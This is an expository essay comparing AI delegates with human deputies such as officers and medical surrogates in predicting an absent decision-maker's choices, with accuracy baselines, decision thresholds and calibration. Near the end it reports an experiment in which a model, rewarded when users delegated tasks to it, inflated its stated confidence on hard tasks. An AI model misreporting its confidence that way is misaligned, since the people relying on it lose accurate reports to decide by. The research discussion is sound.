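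Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose one director rates a trip to the plume 2 out of 7 and another rates it 4. A model given only their demographics guesses 3 for both and is off by one each time. Given their full records, it guesses 3 and 5, which puts the two directors in the right order but is still off by one each time. Correlation is the better sign that a model has picked up something personal. But a delegate serves only one director, and ranking that director correctly against others doesn't help if the rover still goes to the wrong place.

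Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. First, the answers stayed too close to the underlying model, at an average distance of 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information and 0.252 from those of the real person. Second, the twins relied on stereotypes. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the news release for the *Science Advances* version, explains this as answering like an average "woman" instead of an individual one. Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Fourth, they expressed more trust in other people and in technology than their human counterparts did. Fifth, they were hyper-rational, with better knowledge and fewer of the usual errors of judgement. In one earlier test with *Twin-2K-500*, the twins always picked the option that theory recommends, while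 people picked it about 30% of the time.

More information about the person may fix some of this. Given interviews and surveys, the model in the current study by Park and colleagues agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with an impersonal version of itself 64% of the time. Given only demographics, it agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the impersonal version 75% of the time. The richer version also no longer leaned towards the demographic stereotype, but it was just as hyper-rational. That is a problem when the director has often dropped sensible plans to pursue a surprise, because the delegate will tend to choose more prudently than the director would.

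### Splitting an answer into its parts

Low correlations have two possible explanations. The models may be missing something stable about each person, or people's answers may be so erratic that there is little left to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee separated the two by treating an answer as a sum:

answer = *m* + *a* + *b* + *e*

Here *m* is the average answer to the question, *a* is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, *b* is the stable part of their view on this particular question, and *e* is noise that varies between occasions.

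An invented example shows how the split works. Many directors rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to reorder the schedule, send the rover after a short-lived plume, and give away the only spare pump. One director answers twice, a month apart.

| | Schedule | Plume | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all directors (*m*) | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| This director, first time | 73 | 73 | 16 |
| This director, second time | 63 | 87 | 12 |
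| Mean of the two answers | 68 | 80 | 14 |
| Difference from *m* | −2 | +30 | −16 |
| General tendency (*a*) | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Question-specific signal (*b*) | −6 | +26 | −20 |
| Noise in the first answer (*e*) | +5 | −7 | +2 |

The differences from *m* average +4, so this director is slightly more willing than most to say yes. Subtracting that 4 from each difference leaves the part specific to each question. The director is far keener on the plume, and far more protective of the pump, than this general willingness would suggest. Adding the parts for the plume gives the first answer: 50 + 4 + 26 − 7 = 73.

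Measured against the second set of answers, the averages miss by 7, 37 and 18 points, a mean of about 21, which gives a score of 79 out of 100. The director's own first answers miss by 10, 14 and 4, for a score of 91. The averages score as high as 79 even though they give roughly even odds of going to the plume, when the director would almost certainly go.

In real data, the noise does not cancel as neatly as it does here, so two answers are too few to separate signal from noise for any one person. Ahn and colleagues instead estimated each part's contribution across 2,057 people, who had answered 49 questions from *Twin-2K-500* twice, about four weeks apart. Question-specific signal made up 54.8% of the variance in people's differences from the average answer, general tendency 6.4% and noise 38.8%. People are therefore fairly predictable in principle, but most of what is predictable about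 them is specific to particular questions.

The language model recovered about a third of the general tendency and about a tenth of the question-specific signal. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. These are shares of variance, so explaining 10% multiplies the typical remaining error by √0.9, a reduction of only about 5%, compared with about 35% for explaining 58%.

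Ahn and colleagues found that the average-answer baseline scored higher than the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models did contain some personal information, since their small match with individual differences almost vanished when the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between these results and the 13.5 points by which Park's model beat the most common answer. On ten questions about government policies, the model that Ahn and colleagues tested recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific signal. On 29 other questions it recovered less than a hundredth, although people's views were about equally stable in both sets of questions. The General Social Survey has many questions about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and other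 survey answers also covered. Park's team also used a newer model, but Ahn and colleagues did not apply their split to it, so these papers don't show how much a newer model helps by itself.

Lack of information is only part of the problem. In *Twin-2K-500*, a simple statistical method called ridge regression explained 15.35% of the variation between people from the same kind of records, while the language model explained 5.28%. Ridge regression had an advantage because it also learned from other people's answers to each question, but the records still held more information than the language model used.

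Fine-tuning did not close this gap. In the two datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after fine-tuning on human answers, it recovered less question-specific signal afterwards. Another fine-tuned model, tested on a collection of social science experiments, explained 7.57% of individual differences in the studies it had trained on and 0.73% in new ones. This fits Park's result, where training had covered the target questions.

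### Responses to news

A delegate has to predict how a person will respond to new facts, and the person's earlier survey answers are a weak guide to that. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of prediction with 54 people. A questionnaire asked for their opinions on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. It also asked what they would think if circumstances changed, for example if camera footage were kept for only two days and checked only after problems. A chatbot then interviewed them about the same topics without revealing their answers about the changes. Models read the interview and predicted the opinion each person had given in response to a change. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale.

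The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted a person's choices correctly 68.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 58.2% of the time, and people who retook the test after two weeks gave the same answers 85.7% of the time. The model closed 38% of the gap between those two figures, though the retest figure comes from only 13 people.

On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's opinion had changed. When it did detect a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. Li and colleagues call the models change-averse, meaning that they tend to predict that people will keep their earlier opinions. At the station, such a model would probably stick to the director's order against unplanned trips even when news of the plume would lead the director to withdraw it.

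An interview about one topic also did little to help GPT-4o predict a person's reactions on another. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 44.6% when the topics differed, hardly better than the 43.1% from random guessing. Longer interviews did not help with this task either. For 43% of the combinations of person and topic, accuracy was identical whether the model saw five exchanges or all of them.

### Sounding like someone

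A model can imitate a person convincingly in conversation without being able to predict what that person would do. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) devised the Personal Imitation Game in *Who are you?* to test conversational imitation. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person they know and an impersonator, then says which is real. The researchers built a system that imitated one of the authors, using ten years of that author's messages, and asked 20 friends and colleagues to judge.

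Interrogators picked the system over a human friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but with so few rounds, this is weak evidence that the system is indistinguishable from the author. The second result is consistent with people recognising the author anywhere from about 43% to 82% of the time.

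The conversations were about imaginary problems, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. No one compared the system's decisions with those the author would really have made. Wellyanto and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning captured a person's everyday chat style better, while systems that looked things up in the person's past messages did better on opinions and preferences.

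Park and colleagues found something similar when they turned the interviews into bullet points, which removed each person's way of speaking but kept the facts. Accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. A crew therefore has little reason to trust a decision more because the message sounds like the director.

### Agreeing before and after seeing the answer

Showing people a delegate's decision and asking whether they agree can also overrate the delegate. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, the study of end-of-life planning, reports 86.7% agreement between 15 people and an AI agent. The participants read five scenarios about serious illness and chose in each whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, then showed its recommendation and reasons, and the participants said whether they agreed.

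People agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases. But in nine of those 65, the person had chosen the opposite before seeing the recommendation. The *blind match*, which compares the recommendation with the person's earlier choice, was therefore 56 of 75, or about 75%.

The researchers list every decision, so an average-answer baseline can also be calculated. Predicting that everyone would make the most common choice in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 decisions, or 71%. This baseline has a slight advantage because it is calculated from the same 15 people's choices. Even allowing for that, a lead of three decisions is too small to show that the agent had learned anything about the individuals.

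The nine reversals are harder to interpret. The agent's reasons may have persuaded people, or may have helped them see what they wanted all along. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* treats the reversals as a sign that person and agent influenced each other. An experiment could provide better evidence by showing some participants an equally fluent case for the opposite recommendation. If they accepted it just as often, their agreement would be stronger evidence of how persuasive explanations are than of what the participants wanted.

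A blind match, in which the director decides without seeing the delegate's choice, measures how closely the delegate reproduces what the director would have chosen on the spot. Asking the director to endorse the choice afterward is an easier test, because a director may approve a choice they wouldn't have made, especially once another crew is relying on what the delegate promised.

### Picking rocks on Mars

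Software already makes choices on Mars for people on Earth, with great success, though on a narrow task. The Curiosity rover carries ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and reads its composition from the flash. A program called AEGIS can choose the rock. It searches the rover's camera images for geological features, ranks them, selects the best and points the instrument without waiting for Earth, as its engineers Francis and Estlin explain in *Automating Science on Mars* (2018).

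*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports results from 2.5 kilometres of driving into terrain the rover had not seen before. AEGIS picked the kind of material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. This margin over the baseline, achieved in real operations, is far wider than any of the models of individuals achieved.

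However, AEGIS does not model a person. Estlin, Nelson and Wiens (2015) describe an earlier version on the Opportunity rover as choosing targets by objectives that scientists specify. These objectives are advance orders, in the terms used for the director. They work because the team can describe what it wants by features a camera can check, such as a type of rock, and because it wants the same thing at every stop. A poor choice also wastes little more than a laser shot. Even so, NASA JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*, which describes the system's first months on Curiosity, notes that scientists on Earth chose most of ChemCam's targets, with AEGIS giving them a head start after a drive.

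The director could use such a program for the plume by writing down in advance which gases are worth a trip and how much power to use on them. The program wouldn't help with the pump unless the director had thought about lending it before anyone asked.

### From survey answers to decisions at a station

None of the studies of individuals asked people to run anything, so their percentages don't estimate how often a delegate would be right about a rover. A station would be an easier case in some ways, because a director leaves a log of real decisions with real consequences, many of them about the same few matters. Having seen the director rearrange the schedule 50 times is more like having a person's earlier answers, which recovered 58% of the question-specific signal, than like reading a general profile.

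Unfortunately, this advantage is greatest for frequent decisions, where a delegate is least needed because the director could probably write a rule for something that has come up 50 times. For a situation that nobody foresaw, there is no earlier answer to use. The delegate is therefore likely to match the director's choices most closely on the schedule and least closely on the pump, a rare request that involves other people's interests.

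Choosing the average answer is also a stronger baseline for professional decisions than for opinions, because competent directors would agree about many emergencies even if they disagree about politics. A delegate could match the director on nearly all such decisions by choosing what any competent director would choose, so a high overall score would not show how well it matches this director in cases where colleagues would choose differently. A fair test would report those cases separately.

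The closest work on operational decisions comes from battlefield medicine. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a joint British and American trial within In the Moment, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Researchers encode people's preferences and priorities in AI systems and study whether medics are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to a system aligned with them individually. McVay reports in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that closer alignment predicts both trust and delegation. This finding concerns whether medics would hand over a decision. It doesn't show whether the system would then decide as the medic would have with a real casualty, so medics could trust a system before anyone knows how well it matches their choices.

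A delegate with modest fidelity could still be useful if its stated confidence showed which of its predictions were reliable. This requires *calibration*, a match between the delegate's stated confidence and how often it is right. The little evidence available is discouraging. On two of the three topics in *HugAgent*, giving the model more of the interview made it more confident in its wrong predictions of how people would respond to news. A director who supplies the station with years of messages and logs might get a delegate that is more confident about the pump but no more likely to be right.

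## How well human deputies guess what an absent person would choose

People already make decisions for others they cannot reach. An officer acts for a commander who is out of contact, and a daughter tells a hospital what her unconscious father would want. The director of the Mars station could likewise leave urgent decisions to a human deputy on the crew, so an AI delegate's fidelity has to be compared with a deputy's. Researchers have measured how well deputies do in armies and hospitals.

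### Officers who had the plan in front of them

US Army commanders attach a statement of intent to their orders. It explains what the operation is for, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan breaks down. Lawrence Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), tested how well this works in four active-duty battalions. In each, the battalion commander was in the position of the principal and four company commanders were the deputies. The test had five steps:

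1. The battalion commander received orders to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. With a week to prepare, the commander and staff wrote the battalion's own orders, including a statement of intent.
2. The company commanders spent another week writing orders for their companies, then briefed the battalion commander on them.
3. An investigator read all the orders and wrote two reports of unexpected events. In one, the companies could not complete their missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next.
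4. The battalion commander said how each company commander should be expected to respond.
5. The company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commander compared their answers with the expected ones.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them (53%). In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by accident. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches in 32 episodes (34%).

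The best figure to compare with models is probably 14 of 32, or 44%. It includes the three accidental matches, because studies of models count a correct prediction however the model arrived at it, but leaves out the three generous judgements, which would not have counted in a blind match. All of these figures are rough. Even if every episode were independent, 11 matches in 32 would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 52%.

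Successful company commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's orders and statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Unsuccessful commanders generally did not mention the statement of intent. Some made tactical errors, such as moving a company too late to finish the move before the enemy attacked its flank. A few would not act without more information. Others kept to their assigned mission after an event nearby had put the battalion's larger aim at risk, much as change-averse models predict that people will keep their earlier opinions. Some used a term such as "delay" in a different sense from their commander.

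The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those with longer service showed no clear advantage. With only 16 officers, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result counts against assuming that a deputy will learn to decide like the director just by working for them.

The conditions were otherwise favourable. Nobody was under fire, the commanders at each level had a week to prepare their own orders, and the statement of intent contained enough to guide the response. However, Shattuck asked the company commanders what they would do, not what their commander would want, so some of the mismatches may come from officers who never tried to guess his choice.

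### Relatives predicting treatment choices

Medical studies are much larger and test prediction directly. When a patient cannot decide and has left no instructions, doctors in most US states turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies. Patients read about hypothetical illnesses and said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. One scenario described a stroke that had left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake.

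Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of people, the surrogates correctly guessed the patients' choices 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those who had the role as next of kin. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) later reviewed studies that included dementia and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the studies between 64% and 75%.

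These figures need a baseline, as the models' scores did. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, supplied one as a first step towards software that predicts patients' preferences. They used surveys of the American public to derive a crude rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse. The rule used no information about the patient beyond the prognosis, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, while relatives who had known the patient for years were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios.

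The comparison may be unfair to relatives because it left out scenarios whose outcomes the surveys did not cover. Personal knowledge could help more where there is no obvious majority view. The remaining scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates scored 78% on them but 68% overall.

A surrogate's choice can differ from the patient's for reasons other than a wrong guess. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own. Some of their errors may have come from a different attitude to risk. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five said they had decided by what was best for the patient rather than by what the patient would have chosen.

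### Whether talking beforehand helps

The 2006 review found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Clayton and colleagues found five studies in which planning together or hearing the patient's wishes was associated with better predictions, but also two analyses of 2,750 pairs that showed no reduction in errors. Most of this evidence comes from comparing pairs who had talked about the patient's wishes with pairs who hadn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Trials that randomly assign pairs to have the discussion are more informative.

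The largest of these recent trials, Song, Manatunga and colleagues' *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (2024), involved 426 pairs of dialysis patients and surrogates. For some pairs, trained clinic staff led a structured conversation that typically lasted an hour. Pairs counted as agreeing only if both people chose the same goal, comfort or prolonging life, in each of two scenarios. Two weeks later, agreement had risen from 42.4% to 61.0% among pairs assigned to the conversation and from 39.0% to 50.3% among the others.

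Better guessing by the surrogates may not explain all of that gain. The patients answered again after the conversation, which had also made them less torn about their choice, and "I am not sure" counted as disagreement. Some pairs may therefore have come to agree because the patient settled on an answer. Also, 49 of the 231 pairs assigned to the conversation had no second result, compared with 8 of 195 in the other group.

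A smaller Portuguese trial asked patients for their answers only once, which avoided the problem of patients changing them. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022), a doctor went through the patient's written wishes with half of 58 patient-caregiver pairs. A month later, caregivers in that group agreed with the patient more than before on 8 of 12 questions, compared with 3 of 12 in the other group. None of the differences was statistically significant.

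Discussion may increase a surrogate's confidence more than their accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, earlier research suggests that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If right and wrong answers then rise in the same proportion, surrogates make more correct guesses but also more mistakes. A deputy at the station who admits not knowing whether the director would lend the pump has a reason to look for a holding action, but would lose that reason if discussion removed the doubt without making the guess more accurate.

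The content of the talk probably matters. Shattuck advised commanders to explain how they reach decisions and to rehearse unexpected events with their subordinates. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) tried something similar with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each leader described a situation, asked "what if" questions, and discussed the reasons behind each answer. After 45 to 75 minutes, subordinates' answers on a questionnaire matched their leader's more closely than before. The study had no comparison group, so answering the same questions twice could have produced some of the improvement.

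A director on Earth could hold such sessions by exchanging recorded messages, since they aren't urgent. The recordings would help a human deputy and could also be used to train an AI delegate.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Surrogates were right 68% of the time, and the model that Park and colleagues gave a two-hour interview scored 69.4% on survey questions. These figures don't show that the model is as good as a relative, or that both are far better than army officers.

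A surrogate's accuracy score depends heavily on how often people give the same answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* compares what 200 patients would choose with what their surrogates predicted, and finds 76.5% agreement overall. The table covers three of the four scenarios, and its last column gives the average-answer baseline, calculated from the study's counts.

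| Choice offered | Surrogates right | Always predicting the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a place in a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |

Only five patients refused the drug in the first scenario, and the surrogates identified one of them. A statistic called *kappa* allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

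kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so patients and surrogates paired at random would agree 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the fourth scenario it was −0.02, no better than chance. When almost everyone gives the same answer, a few people's disagreements can lower kappa sharply, but it still shows that 96% agreement can be barely better than chance.

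Accuracy also varies with the situation, even when the people stay the same. In one study that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, surrogates were 71% accurate about severe dementia and 36% accurate about a stroke. The number of possible answers also differs between studies. Guessing at random is right half the time on a yes-or-no question about resuscitation, but an officer deciding where to send a company has no fixed list of answers. Shattuck doesn't report how often an officer from another battalion would have matched the battalion commanders' answers, or how often the commanders would have given the same answers if asked again later.

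To compare a delegate with a deputy, the station would have to give both the same cases. It could adapt Shattuck's procedure by recording the director's answers first, then putting the cases to the delegate, a crew member who knows the director, and a competent outsider who does not. Comparing the others' scores with the outsider's would show how much of their success came from knowing the director.

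### Why people accept deputies who often guess wrong

Hospitals kept asking relatives after the accuracy figures came out. The philosopher Dan Brock defended the practice even though he knew of several studies in which relatives guessed patients' choices little better than chance. *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* (Brock, 1996) gives several reasons, only some of which depend on accuracy.

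One of Brock's reasons for relying on surrogates is that the patient may have chosen them. The right to make your own decisions includes choosing who will decide when you can't, and Brock thinks this protects some poor choices of surrogate as well as good ones. Relatives also usually care about the patient, and they are the people most affected by the decision after the patient. Surrogates must act in good faith, and others can try to have them removed if they go seriously against the patient's wishes or interests. Brock adds that no other group, such as doctors or court-appointed lawyers, had been shown to predict better. A more accurate predictor would undermine that last argument.

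Not all patients put a surrogate's accuracy first. Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014), in *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, found no single goal that a clear majority ranked highest. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the accuracy studies to the *Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which couples predict each other's answers, and argues that researchers' preoccupation with accuracy has kept them from seeing how surrogates decide.

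A delegate that only imitates has fewer of these supports. The director could choose it, as a patient chooses a surrogate, and that choice would lend some support if the director understood where the delegate tends to go wrong. But unlike a crew member, who has to live with the result, the delegate has no stake in the station. The director can also ask a human deputy to justify a decision and hold them responsible for it, whatever legal powers the deputy has. If a delegate errs, the director or whoever built it is responsible.

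Independent judgement is the largest difference between a human deputy and a delegate built purely to predict the director's choices. A deputy who guesses wrongly about the director may still make a sensible decision, because they also consider what would be good for the station, though the company commander who would have exposed a flank shows that this is not guaranteed. A deputy who promises the spare pump against the director's wishes may at least have checked that the station could manage without it. The delegate's only justification for the same promise would be its prediction that the director would agree, so it would have no justification left if the director objected.

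## How accurate a delegate must be before acting beats waiting

If the delegate's only justification for a decision is that the director would have agreed, its prediction has to be likely enough to be right. How likely depends on the benefit of a correct prediction, the harm from a wrong one, and what happens if the delegate does nothing.

### The threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the delegate's choice matches the one the director would have made. A match gains *G*, a mismatch loses *L*, and waiting or taking a holding action is worth *W*, which is negative if waiting does harm. All three use the same scale, with zero for a day that goes as planned. Acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it beats waiting when

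*p* > (*W* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a trip to the plume gains 10 if the director would have sent the rover, and loses 10 in power and working time if not. Waiting means missing the plume, which loses 2, so *W* = −2. The threshold is then 8/20, or 0.40, so the delegate should send the rover even if the director would have been slightly more likely to refuse than to agree. If a mismatch lost 1,000 instead, the threshold would be 998/1,010, or about 0.988.

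The same rule gives the largest acceptable chance of a mismatch, (*G* − *W*) / (*G* + *L*), which is 60% in the first example and 1.2% in the second. A better holding action brings *W* closer to *G*, which lowers this limit. If holding preserves the whole benefit until the director answers, *W* equals *G* and the delegate should wait if there is any chance of a mismatch.

Giving *W* a single value is a simplification, because missing the plume is a loss only if the director wanted the sample. Counting the −2 only in that case raises the threshold from 0.40 to 10/22, or about 0.45.

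Sometimes a crew member would decide if the delegate didn't. If that person would match the director with probability *q*, and the gains and losses are the same, then *W* = *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* and the threshold is *q*. The delegate then only has to match the director more often than the crew member would, whatever the stakes. But a holding action may still be better than letting either of them decide.

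### How the threshold changes with delay

When a decision can wait but its benefit shrinks in the meantime, the threshold depends on the delay. Suppose the benefit starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 for every minute the station waits, and the director answers immediately and correctly. Then *W* = 10 − 0.05*R*, with *R* in minutes.

| Round trip (*R*) | Roughly where | *W* | Threshold if *L* = 10 | Threshold if *L* = 1,000 |
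|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Mars at its closest | 9.7 | 0.985 | 0.9997 |
| 40 minutes | Mars when far away | 8 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 80 minutes | Jupiter | 6 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| 180 minutes | Saturn | 1 | 0.55 | 0.991 |
| 500 minutes | Neptune | −15 | below 0 | 0.975 |

With *L* = 10, a delegate that is right 85% of the time should wait if the director is on Mars but act if the director is at Jupiter. At Neptune's distance, waiting does more harm than a mismatch would, so acting on any guess is better than waiting. With *L* = 1,000, the delegate must be right more than 97.5% of the time before acting beats waiting, even when the director is at Neptune.

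Longer delay therefore lowers the accuracy a delegate needs to justify acting, but it may also make the delegate less accurate, since its information about the director is older. A delegate at Jupiter would act more often than the same one on Mars, and the director would have made more of its decisions differently.

### The director's three decisions

The values below are invented, but their order follows from the earlier description of the station.

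| Decision | *G* | *L* | *W* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder tomorrow's schedule | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Send the rover to the plume | 10 | 10 | −2 | 0.40 |
| Promise the pump, when the alternative is silence | 10 | 1,000 | −2 | 0.988 |
| Promise the pump, when the alternative is to reserve it | 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.993 |

The schedule has a higher threshold than the plume, although a mistake about the schedule does less harm. Because the director can reopen the schedule later, a wrong choice and waiting both do little harm. If a delegate is 60% sure, reordering the schedule does worse than waiting by only 0.2 on average. At the same confidence, sending the rover does better than waiting by 4.

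With the pump, however, a delegate that makes the promise when it is 90% sure the director would agree does 94 worse on average than one that reserves the pump. It would also be hard to show that any delegate meets the threshold of 0.988. Even if a delegate made no mistakes in testing, the station would need about 250 comparable cases to be 95% confident that its accuracy was above the threshold, and a director probably won't receive that many requests for the only spare pump.

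### Average accuracy is the wrong number

A delegate's overall score is not the *p* in the formula. Suppose a delegate faces 100 decisions and matches the director on 95 of them. Each match gains 10. A mismatch loses 10 on any of 95 low-stakes decisions and 1,000 on any of the five high-stakes ones. Acting every time gains 900 in total if all five mismatches fall on low-stakes decisions, but loses 4,050 if they fall on the high-stakes ones. Waiting every time loses 200, at 2 per decision.

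Mismatches could well cluster in high-stakes decisions, because these tend to be unusual and the delegate has few earlier answers to learn from. The station therefore needs to know how likely the delegate is to match the person on the particular decision, so the delegate's confidence has to be calibrated for high-stakes decisions as well as low-stakes ones.

Language models often overstate their confidence when they express it in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. If a delegate had to be at least 85% likely to be right before acting, the average stated confidence would meet that threshold even though the actual accuracy would not. The gap widened on harder questions because the models remained just as confident while their accuracy fell.

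If overconfidence were constant, the station could correct it by subtracting nine points from every figure. Confidence is harder to correct when it is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence didn't usefully indicate whether an answer was correct, and was sometimes higher for wrong answers. This was a case study of one narrow task, but much of a delegate's work is also inferring things about a person from their words.

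Another way to measure confidence is to give the model a fixed list of options and read off the probability it assigns to each. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) compared this method with having the same model state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, in a sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for the option probabilities and 12.5 for the stated confidence. A station could use option probabilities by having the delegate choose between "send", "stay" and "film from the station". However, the assistant's test cases came from the same simulation as the cases used to set it up, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a situation nobody foresaw.

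Incentives can distort the confidence a model reports, even when it has accurate probabilities. In an experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a model its true chance of success on each task, and the model gained when a user delegated the task to it. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low. Rewarding a delegate during training for the number of decisions it takes could encourage the same behaviour.

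### Acting only when confident

A delegate with calibrated confidence can choose to act only on the predictions it is surest of. This is called *selective action*, and the share of decisions on which the delegate acts is its *coverage*.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated delegate faces 100 decisions. It is 98% sure about 20 of them, 90% sure about 30, 75% sure about 30, and 55% sure about the last 20. If *G* = 10, *L* = 50 and *W* = 0, the threshold is 50/60, or about 0.83.

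| Act if confidence is at least | Coverage | Mismatches among decisions taken | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 20% | 2.0% | 176 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 6.8% | 296 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 13.6% | 146 |
| Any level | 100% | 19.9% | −194 |

Acting on everything is worse than doing nothing, even though the delegate is right 80% of the time. Acting only at 0.90 or above gives the best total, as the threshold implies.

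The third row shows why the limit on mismatches has to apply to each decision separately, not to the average. A threshold of 0.83 allows a mismatch rate of up to 17%, and the decisions in that row average 13.6%, which is within the limit. But 30 of them are decisions on which the delegate is only 75% sure, and each of those loses 5 on average.

Common methods of setting a cut-off control the average error rate. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures errors on a set of test cases, adds a margin for chance, and picks the loosest cut-off that still meets a target error rate. With high probability, the error rate among accepted answers then stays below the target. Such a guarantee depends on new cases resembling the test cases, which is doubtful for the unforeseen decisions that a delegate exists to handle.

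Liu and Du tested selective action on a larger set of simulated decisions. Their target was for the assistant to be wrong on at most 10% of the decisions it settled alone. Fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% of 1,512 decisions straight to a manager. The assistant settled 38.0% and passed the remaining 19.5% to the salesperson because its prediction was too uncertain. It was right about whether to commit in 89.4% of the decisions it settled, just short of the target. The pricing rules alone, without any model, were also right in 89.4% of those decisions.

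Adding the model made the system somewhat better at avoiding risky sales. Among the decisions the model settled, 15 led to a sale whose profit margin later fell below the permitted minimum, compared with 26 under the rules alone. But it also made 90 unnecessary referrals to the manager. Of 49 risky cases that no fixed rule covered, the system referred 11 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson. The other 15, nearly a third, also got past the confidence check.

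The assistant could also pass doubtful cases to someone available to decide them. A delegate on Mars cannot get the director's decision in time, so it has to leave those cases to the crew or find an action that keeps the situation stable until the director replies. If neither is possible, waiting means accepting whatever happens in the meantime.

A separate program should apply the threshold, because models given the same rule don't reliably follow it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offered models one point for a right answer, none for declining and a stated penalty λ for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is the threshold above with *G* = 1, *L* = λ and *W* = 0. At a penalty of 100, it should be 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when instructed to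 use their confidence to decide. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found more caution in models that could accept or decline contracts they might fail to complete. All of them behaved as if they were risk-averse, so models' caution may depend on how the choice is presented.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves to each model's stated confidence, instead of relying on the model to apply it. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models. But every average was still below zero, the score for never answering, because the models' stated confidence was too high. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

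### What a question is worth when the answer comes late

An assistant that is unsure can usually ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate whether a question is worth asking as follows:

value of a question = value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now − cost of asking

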